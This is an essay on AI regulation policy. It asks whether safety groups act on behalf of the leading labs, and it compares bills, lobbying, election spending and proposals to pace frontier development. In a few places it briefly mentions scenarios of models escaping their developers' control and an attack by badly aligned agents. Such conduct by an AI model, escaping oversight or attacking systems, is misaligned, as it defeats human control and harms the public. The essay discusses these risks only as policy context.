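The FRONTIER Act treats the release of a model's weights as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. For the very large developers, including Meta, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the safeguards were adequate for the expected benefits to outweigh the risk. That test will be harder to pass for an open release, since the developer cannot repair a published model. The verifier can recommend changes but cannot forbid the release. If it sees an imminent catastrophe,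 it must refer the matter to the secretary.

Unless it provided otherwise, an emergency order would also apply to models made by altering the suspended one, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. A small company might then find that its product was built on an open model under a federal order. The act binds outsiders only if they know of the order and act in concert with the developer, so an independent user might not be bound. No court has interpreted the clause yet, so a careful investor would count it as a risk of building on open models.

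The definition of a frontier model is similarly unclear about start-ups that adapt someone else's model. Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run together with any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A start-up that spends $50,000 adapting a very large open model can argue that it never trained a frontier model itself. That is the sensible reading, but one more sentence in the definition would make it explicit.

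### When computing gets cheaper

Ball objects that a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover "smaller firms that might lack the ability to comply". Falling computing costs support his objection. If each new generation of chips halves the price of an operation, a training run of 10^26 operations that cost $140 million would cost $70 million after one generation and $35 million after two. In 2025 the researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A few companies will make many of those models, but the total is far more than the handful that legislators had in mind.

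A second trend works the other way, as better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ball put the gain at about 400 percent a year. Small developers may therefore build models as capable as today's most dangerous ones without reaching 10^26 operations. The threshold would then cover too many harmless models and miss some risky ones. Levine assumed that exempt companies build less dangerous systems, and this becomes less true each year.

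Revenue and spending tests protect small firms from the first problem, because cheap chips alone do not give a company high revenue or spending. Ball recommends regulating firms instead of models for a related reason, which is that companies change their models almost weekly. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It also helps new firms by letting the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but never lower them.

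Accusers can reply that legislators may lower thresholds later. Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, includes findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. In a post, the Canary Institute proposes changing the FRONTIER Act so that officials can lower the computing threshold. There is a good safety argument for this, given the gains in efficiency. But it would also bring new firms under the law one by one, so there is some evidence that the present exemptions are temporary.

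### Just below the line

The Illinois audit applies to a company with $501 million in revenue but not to one with $499 million, which could in theory persuade a growing firm to stay small. If compliance costs $2 million, the incentive is weak. A firm that crosses the line would recover that cost by increasing its revenue another 0.4 percent if its margins are very high, or about 2 percent if it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar. Few start-ups would give up growth to avoid that. If compliance cost $10 million, the firm that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar would need 10 percent more revenue, and some firms might hesitate.

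Illinois also divides the cost of running its programme among the large developers. The law gives each a "pro rata" share without defining the term. If the state charged every company the same amount, the newest large developer would pay as much as Google, whereas it would pay almost nothing if the charge were proportional to revenue. The agency that writes the fee schedule could choose to charge by revenue.

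The revenue test counts affiliates, so a start-up controlled by a large technology company gets no exemption. An independent start-up keeps its exemption until its own sales pass $500 million, and by then it is the kind of competitor a16z had in mind when it argued that thresholds exempt only firms that do not yet compete. In Illinois, it must then publish a safety framework, produce quarterly summaries of internal risks, undergo an annual audit and pay a fee. Under the 2023 licensing framework, it would have needed the government's permission before it had sold anything.

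## Do the leading labs support the same laws as the safety groups?

If the safety groups campaign on behalf of the leading labs, the two should usually want the same laws. They seemed to in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI and several safety groups all favoured licensing. Legislators have since written specific bills, and most of the labs have opposed the strict ones. Anthropic is the main exception, but it has usually asked for a weaker bill than the safety groups wanted.

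The table gives each side's position, based on its letters and public statements except where a cell mentions lobbyists, trade groups or press reports.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | a16z | Main safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (2023) | Proposed it | Asked for testing and audits instead | Preferred to rely on existing agencies | Its chief AI scientist opposed regulating research | Opposed | Several in favour, including the Center for AI Policy |
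| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | "Support if amended"; later judged that benefits probably outweighed costs | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025) | Had asked for federal preemption | Opposed | Had asked for federal preemption | In favour, by press reports | In favour | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU schemes instead | Endorsed | Its trade groups opposed | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it | Critical; wanted Congress to act instead | Encode co-sponsored it |
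| RAISE Act (2025) | Welcomed the amended law | Criticised the bill, then welcomed the amended law | Its trade groups opposed | Its trade groups opposed | Opposed | Encode in favour |
| Federal bills (2026) | Lobbyists backed parts of the FRONTIER Act | Circulated its own draft, weaker on enforcement | Signed the voluntary White House accord | Signed the voluntary White House accord | Wants one federal standard aimed at harmful uses | Preferred the FRONTIER Act to Anthropic's draft; ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence |

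The leading labs and safety groups agree on some things. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September 2026 that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. Disclosure is among the least burdensome duties for a large lab. The two sides' serious disagreements are about liability, the government's power to stop a model, and whether states may go further than Congress.

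### What OpenAI asked for and what it opposed

On 16 May 2023 Altman gave a Senate subcommittee a three-part plan. A new agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and could revoke licences. It would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent experts would audit the companies. A month earlier, Jeff Alstott of RAND had been sending congressional staff his own licensing proposal. Licensing is the rule most likely to keep new firms out, so Gurley and LeCun had some reason for suspicion.

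On actual legislation, however, OpenAI was already asking for lighter regulation. In 2022 it sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system under the planned AI Act. TIME published the paper in June 2023.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which required precautions and a yearly audit but no licence. On 21 August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He said Congress should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices, and that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The following May, in answer to a question from US Senator Ted Cruz, Altman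 said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous".

A company that wanted licences in order to shut out competitors would be unlikely to have dropped the idea while those competitors were catching up. Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have found it easy to support a licensing system that no one had yet drafted. Either way, the accusers can point to a motive and a speech, but OpenAI then worked against the kind of rule that was supposed to protect it. This does not answer the other charge, corrosive capture, because a lab that calls for strict regulation in general but opposes each strict bill may be weakening rules that the public needs.

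OpenAI has since moved partway back toward its earlier position. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, drawing on the Washington Examiner, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions of the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. The bill would license the organisations that check the largest developers, but not their models.

### Anthropic and the state bills

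Anthropic took a middle position on SB 1047. In a July 2024 letter, it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and limit the state's power to sue before any harm occurred to narrow cases. It also wanted the quality of a company's safety plan to count in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care if a catastrophe occurred.

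In August legislators removed the agency and cut back the power to sue early, and Anthropic's view of the bill changed. On 21 August, the same day as Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored the stronger version and had to accept the weaker one. This is some of the best evidence that a lab's lobbying changed a clause, and the lab was lobbying for looser rules.

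Elon Musk also said that California should probably pass SB 1047. His company, xAI, was then about a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. If the bill had mainly protected established labs, a challenger would have been unlikely to support it. However, Musk was also in a legal fight with OpenAI and may have enjoyed opposing the company.

SB 53, Wiener's next attempt, dropped the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and undergo audits. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the bill would require what it and other labs were already doing, so that competition would not tempt a lab to disclose less. Anthropic would therefore lose little by complying and gain some protection against less careful rivals.

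This episode fits the accusation better than the others considered here, since Encode and Anthropic both backed SB 53 and it placed very little burden on Anthropic. But the bill also placed very little burden on start-ups, and the safety groups had asked for much more the year before. Amodei has since written, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, that Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. Anthropic's endorsement supports his claim a little, because in it the company said that developers should eventually have to give more detail about their tests.

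New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a risk to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then had the bill amended to resemble SB 53, and in December both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its plans to restructure as more of a business. OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the nonprofits that criticised those plans, and in 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed at least seven of them, by NBC's count. That August, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring and was campaigning for SB 53 at the time.

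In October Calvin wrote on X that OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Kwon replied that Encode's support for Musk's case raised fair questions about who was funding the group. The question about money had some basis, because Musk had once given millions to the Future of Life Institute, which has funded Encode. But messages to legislators about SB 53 had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

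The subpoenas count heavily against the accusation that safety groups work for the labs in general, because companies do not normally subpoena their own front groups. An accuser can still answer that some donors hold shares in Anthropic and would benefit from trouble for OpenAI. The way to test this is to look at how the same groups treat Anthropic when it asks for something they oppose.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

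Anthropic opposed federal preemption in 2025. *In 10 years, all bets are off* reports that Amodei sympathised with companies' worries about inconsistent state laws but called a ten-year freeze on those laws "far too blunt an instrument". He proposed a federal transparency standard instead. After the Senate rejected the freeze, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected preemption to return in another form, which it did that December. According to The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, supporters failed to get it into the annual defence bill, and the president then signed an executive order against some state AI laws.

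In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for a federal law. It wrote that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic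 quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and that no other agency or official could stop a model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would replace state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, a judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the labs could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later.

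Calvin wrote that the draft had made him "viscerally angry". His main objection was that it would require judges to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, but not require them to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model running, and that it would also take away powers that state courts already have. He concluded that the bill would leave the public less protected against catastrophe than existing law does. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, added that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework, so by Anthropic's own condition it should not have preempted anything.

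Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more positive, calling the draft "pretty reasonable". He thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing it, and he preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he warned that unless auditors had to be licensed, they would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Bullock also saw why a careful company might want a judge involved. Defense Secretary Hegseth had attacked Anthropic in February, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A president hostile to one lab could abuse a broad power to shut models down. Mowshowitz concluded, more harshly, that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared the government's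 inability to enforce rules against everyone.

This motive differs from the one the accusers describe. A rule that makes it hard for the government to stop Anthropic's models would give its competitors, including start-ups, the same protection.

Encode and Transformer, the newsletter that published Hashim's article, also have donors with ties to Anthropic. Encode has had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder led Anthropic's first investment round, and Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. Encode and Transformer both attacked the bill within days of the leak, about a month before Anthropic sold shares to the public. If their funders expected them to protect the company, that did not stop them from attacking the bill.

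Within three days of the leak, Anthropic said it would rewrite the preemption clause, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough". In this case, the safety groups' criticism seems to have influenced a lab, rather than the reverse.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

Calvin followed up with nine complaints about Anthropic's conduct. Besides the draft bill, he listed $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the company's decision to drop its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show its models were safe. He also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that hacking incidents involving Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retracted that claim.

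Amodei thanked Calvin in a long reply and wrote that large AI companies should face harsh criticism almost every day. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he considered the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, defended the changed promise as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Its biological safeguards are strict enough to annoy legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise looser ones. It also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

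The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for what it believes is safety, but weaker evidence about its lobbying. Some items, such as support for limits on chip exports to China, would also slow competitors. Most of the others concern Anthropic's own products, and a company can be careful with its products and still lobby for a weak law. Amodei's best reply on legislation was that he had argued publicly in June for government power to block releases, when few others in the industry would. But the draft his staff took to Congress allowed that power only under the conditions that had angered Calvin.

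### The November essay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation much stricter than the October draft. The table compares the two with the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Licensed, for the very largest developers | Registered, with no licence | Government staff, or private bodies with a government licence |
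| When the government may block a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from three named causes, with a judge's order | Also when a model is too capable for its safeguards |
| State safety laws | Federal law replaces many of them | Federal law replaces many, and states may not suspend models | States may go further in most areas |

The essay also proposes a waiting period, which neither bill includes, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that compliance should not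 protect a company from lawsuits. The second point partly answers Erickson's complaint that the September essay left out liability.

The timing allows a cynical explanation, which is that Anthropic may expect strict rules and prefer to help design them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, points out that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so a stricter law has become more likely whatever Anthropic wants. The criticism in October may also have persuaded Amodei, or his own view may always have been stricter than his lobbyists'. Anthropic's lobbying once these provisions appear in a bill will be better evidence than the essay, which is only an outline.

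David Sacks's charge that Amodei's lobbyists were working against Amodei's own words rested on one clause in Anthropic's draft. Amodei had written that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". According to a passage in Hot Air that includes Sacks's question about the lobbyists, the draft defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and about 1 percent of what today's leading models use. If that were the draft's only test, Sacks would have a strong point, because many start-ups could pay for a run of that size. It would cost about $14 million, by the same rough calculation that put a run at the state threshold at $140 million.

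Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the June framework, which the bill builds on, would cover only developers that meet a computing threshold and also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. If the draft kept the revenue-or-budget test, its lower computing threshold would hardly affect small firms, but the draft would still cover a well-funded newcomer with no sales. Anyone with the leaked text can check whether the draft kept the test, so this is a better question to argue about than Amodei's motives.

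### An agreement to slow down

The disagreement over pacing began with employees. Those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter asking the government for a slowdown, spoke for themselves, not for their employers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his first essay in September, borrowed the letter's title and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. By pacing he meant giving companies time to make each model safe and evaluators time to check it, not stopping. Under his plan, the labs would first admit evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with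 countries such as China.

The second step could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly might well be such an agreement. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defense that competitive bidding among engineers would make buildings unsafe. Amodei conceded that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

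Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and offer another way to organise safety talks. Hanley also co-wrote the 2024 antimonopoly report on Big Tech and AI. From the right, *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative also objects, arguing that pacing would greatly benefit Anthropic at the expense of newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that his company is winning the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

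An exemption that only let labs share incident reports and warn each other about dangerous behaviour would be hard to use against a start-up. One that let them agree on release dates would allow the three or four strongest companies to divide up the market, and Hanley and Rao's suspicion would be fair. In November Amodei gave the main role to a government agency, which would set the limits and block models that failed to meet them. The labs would then have less need to agree among themselves, although they would still lobby over where the agency set the limits.

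Amodei's rivals have committed to less. Altman said he agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The safety groups are divided as well. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while ControlAI campaigns to outlaw the superintelligence Anthropic is trying to build.

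Companies don't need an antitrust exemption to lobby for a law together. In the 1950s a group of eastern railways paid a publicity firm to campaign against truckers, and the firm made the campaign look like the work of independent citizens and civic groups. The railways persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court held in the Noerr case that the Sherman Act did not forbid such lobbying, even when the aim was to hurt a competitor.

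The railways did almost exactly what the accusers say the labs are doing. The truckers could prove it because the railways had hired and paid the firm. Nobody has shown a similar contract, payment or instruction from a lab to a safety group.

### How a lab could still profit

A lab can benefit from a safety group without controlling it. The group persuades legislators that they must act, and the lab then offers them a milder proposal than the group wanted. Yandle's bootleggers gained from the Baptists' campaigns without having to meet them, and Anthropic could likewise gain from Encode's campaigns even if it disliked the group.

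SB 1047 and the October draft both partly fit this pattern. Anthropic asked for the state to have fewer powers, and in 2024 it got many of the changes it wanted. The October draft would also have replaced state laws that the safety groups had helped to pass. But the public rather than start-ups would suffer most of the harm if the milder rule proved too weak. That is the corrosive capture Carpenter and Moss describe, and the remedy for it is stronger rules, whereas Sacks and Andreessen want fewer. The fit is also incomplete because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite the amendments, and Congress has not passed Anthropic's draft.

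Anthropic's milder rules could still support the charge of regulatory capture if particular clauses were strict enough to hurt newcomers. The clearest candidates, such as a waiting period for new models or a low computing threshold, date from autumn 2026 and are not yet law.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, has observed that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to protect them from competition. Ball now works at OpenAI, as he mentions in a post Mowshowitz reprinted, so he is no longer neutral, but the table mostly supports his claim. Airlines and railways, the classic examples in this literature, sought government control over who could compete with them, whereas software companies have more often asked the government not to regulate them.

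There are exceptions. In 2020 Microsoft supported a Washington State law on facial recognition, sponsored by a senator who also worked for Microsoft. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed it as too weak. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed that websites keep their protection from liability for users' posts only if they had systems for finding unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, but many smaller sites did not.

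Altman called for licensing in 2023, which looks like another exception, but OpenAI did not keep calling for it. Anthropic's October draft is closer to what the industry usually does, because its most unusual clauses would have protected the company from officials who wanted to switch off its models.

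## Who spends more on AI lobbying and elections?

AI companies and their investors almost certainly spend far more than safety groups on registered lobbying, while the safety groups' donors have visibly given more to policy research and fellowships. The two sides spent similar amounts on the 2026 elections, and which side spent more depends on what is counted. Anthropic complicates every comparison because it is a leading lab that also funds a campaign for stricter rules.

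### Federal lobbying

Organisations that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. The 2026 figures in this table combine first-half totals with third-quarter filings. The first-half totals come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which took them from the Financial Times, and the third-quarter filings come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

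| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | about 3 | 3.75 |
| Anthropic | 0.28 | 0.72 | about 3 | 5.64 |

Nvidia, which sells chips to all the labs, increased its lobbying spending from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026 and $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year.

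The companies' own reports for that quarter total only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia uses the definition of lobbying in tax law, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying statute. The tax definition also covers state lobbying and appeals to the public, which makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with theirs but does not explain why the same reports produce two totals. POGO may have added reports from outside firms that the companies hired, which would count some money twice.

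Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's third-quarter spending at $5.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported together. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year and Microsoft about $5 million. Much of this has nothing to do with AI safety. For example, Apple's record $3.1 million for the third quarter covered subjects including tariffs, chip manufacturing and age checks in app stores, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, which cites The Verge.

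POGO, The Verge and the Financial Times counted only companies, so their totals leave out the safety groups. Tax law sets a rough limit on part of the missing sum, because a charity that chooses the standard spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large it is. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, so matching it would have taken 26 charities at that limit. The safety groups' political arms have no such limit, but they are small compared with Meta.

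The filings also omit which side a lobbyist took, so a company that supports a bill and one that opposes it can file the same entry. Anthropic listed AI provisions in a children's online safety bill, export controls and a bill on data centres' electricity costs. OpenAI listed safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is wrong if Anthropic, which outspent OpenAI by half this year, wants at least some regulation.

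### The states

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law are all state laws, and spending is hardest to track at the state level. Each state keeps its own register of lobbyists and has its own definition of lobbying, and no federal agency combines the registers. A comparison based on federal filings therefore leaves out state-level spending, although states have made the only binding American rules on severe AI risks.

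*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker whose figures need confirming, lists $45 million in one Meta committee and $20 million in another, for use in California. Both were dormant in June 2026, and Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million by then. If the figures are right, Meta had set aside more for state politics than OpenAI and Anthropic have reported for federal lobbying since 2023.

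### Grants and fellowships

The safety side's donors lead here. The Open Philanthropy grants that reporters documented to CSET, RAND, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety from 2019 to 2023 total about $130 million. That is seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic together reported for federal lobbying from 2023 to September 2026.

But the two sums buy different things. A lobbyist asks a senator to change a clause in a bill, while much of CSET's work concerns subjects such as Chinese technology, and most of RAND's money was for biosecurity. A private foundation must list its grants in its tax return, and Open Philanthropy also published a database of its grants, but a company does not have to publish what it pays a think tank or university. Technology companies and Eric Schmidt have also paid for government fellows and staff, but no database gives a total for industry. The donors' lead could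 shrink a good deal if companies had to publish the same information.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the industry's main election group, was founded in August 2025. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It funds Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the group's mission as opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI. In practice, the group wants one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws.

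The Leading the Future network has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's tracker, which is based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Those four people supplied 93 percent of the total, so the network depends on fewer donors than most of the safety groups.

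Leading the Future claims to have raised more than its FEC filings show. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that the group claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and to hold $70 million at the end of the year. The filings showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The group's count included affiliated nonprofits, which would explain the extra $20 million in cash. The rest of the gap is probably money that donors had pledged but not yet given. By April the group's claimed total had reached $140 million, but Brockman later backed out of giving a second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

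One of those nonprofits is Build American AI, which runs issue campaigns and organises supporters against stricter rules. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that can lobby without limit and does not have to name its donors. Its director, Nathan Leamer, defends the industry's role in writing AI rules, saying in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026) that excluding the people who build the technology would produce "ignorant policy". In the same article, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, replies that officials should collect information from companies but not let them write the rules. Leamer's argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the public knew who funds his group.

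Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an Intercept investigation, reports that the super PAC also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Bot Mutiny reports no ruling on the complaint.

### Public First and Anthropic's gift

Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads it. Its parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) like Build American AI and has three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans.

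Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million and, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), barred the group from spending it on elections. Sledge also links to a Reuters report of 22 July about a $20 million donation. This may be a second gift, which would bring the total to $40 million, because Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had described Anthropic's gift five days earlier.

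The ban on using Anthropic's money for elections matters less than it seems to, because that money can free up other donations. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and wants to spend $20 million on issue campaigns and the rest on elections. Without Anthropic, it has $10 million for elections. If Anthropic pays for the issue campaigns, the group can spend all $30 million on elections.

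Anthropic's staff gave to elections directly. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the Public First super PAC had raised $4.91 million by the end of September. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and four other Anthropic employees gave a combined $2.15 million. So at least 64 percent of the super PAC's money came from Anthropic employees, before most of the staff could sell shares.

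The distinction between donor-funded and company-funded advocacy therefore does not hold for Public First. Unlike the eastern railways, which hid their payments to a publicity firm, Anthropic pays openly. Its announcement is much better evidence that a leading lab finances the campaign for AI rules than Moskovitz's shareholding is.

Whether Anthropic gets what it wants is less clear. Public First spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, who criticised Anthropic's leaked draft bill four months later. The network also helped Scott Wiener, whose bill SB 1047 Anthropic had asked legislators to weaken. Leicht writes that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected with Public First, ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan over the Great American AI Act, because the draft would have overridden state laws. One advertisement showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.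 Anthropic's own October draft also overrode state laws, so if Anthropic was paying for allies who would follow its line on preemption, it does not seem to have got them.

The Stanford Review says that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Representative Ted Lieu's campaign committee and first among contributors to Representative Jay Obernolte's. But companies cannot legally give to candidates' committees. Such rankings normally group donations from employees, their families and company-sponsored committees under the employer's name, so they don't show that Anthropic directed the gifts.

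### The races of 2026

The Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which cites TechCrunch, leaving $23.3 million for Public First. Citation Needed also recorded a total of $23.3 million in spending by Public First's super PACs, so Public First probably bought few advertisements for or against candidates after the primaries.

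After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gave higher totals and ranked the networks in the opposite order.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Independent spending on candidates, by FEC filings | $37.3 million | $23.3 million |
| Total after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
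| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The FEC figures cover ads and other spending that openly support or oppose a candidate. They leave out running costs, gifts to other committees, such as the $3 million Public First gave to a group supporting Wiener, and ads that attack a policy without asking for a vote. These omissions probably account for much of the $40 million difference between Public First's two totals, but readers cannot verify the higher one. The super PACs also reported spending $10 million more than they raised, so those two figures may cover different dates or leave out the parent nonprofit's money.

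A count from June does little to settle which side spends more. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $28 million from pro-safety groups and $22 million from the other side, using figures from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The $28 million may include safety committees outside Public First's network. Final FEC reports will narrow the range but will not show the nonprofits' finances.

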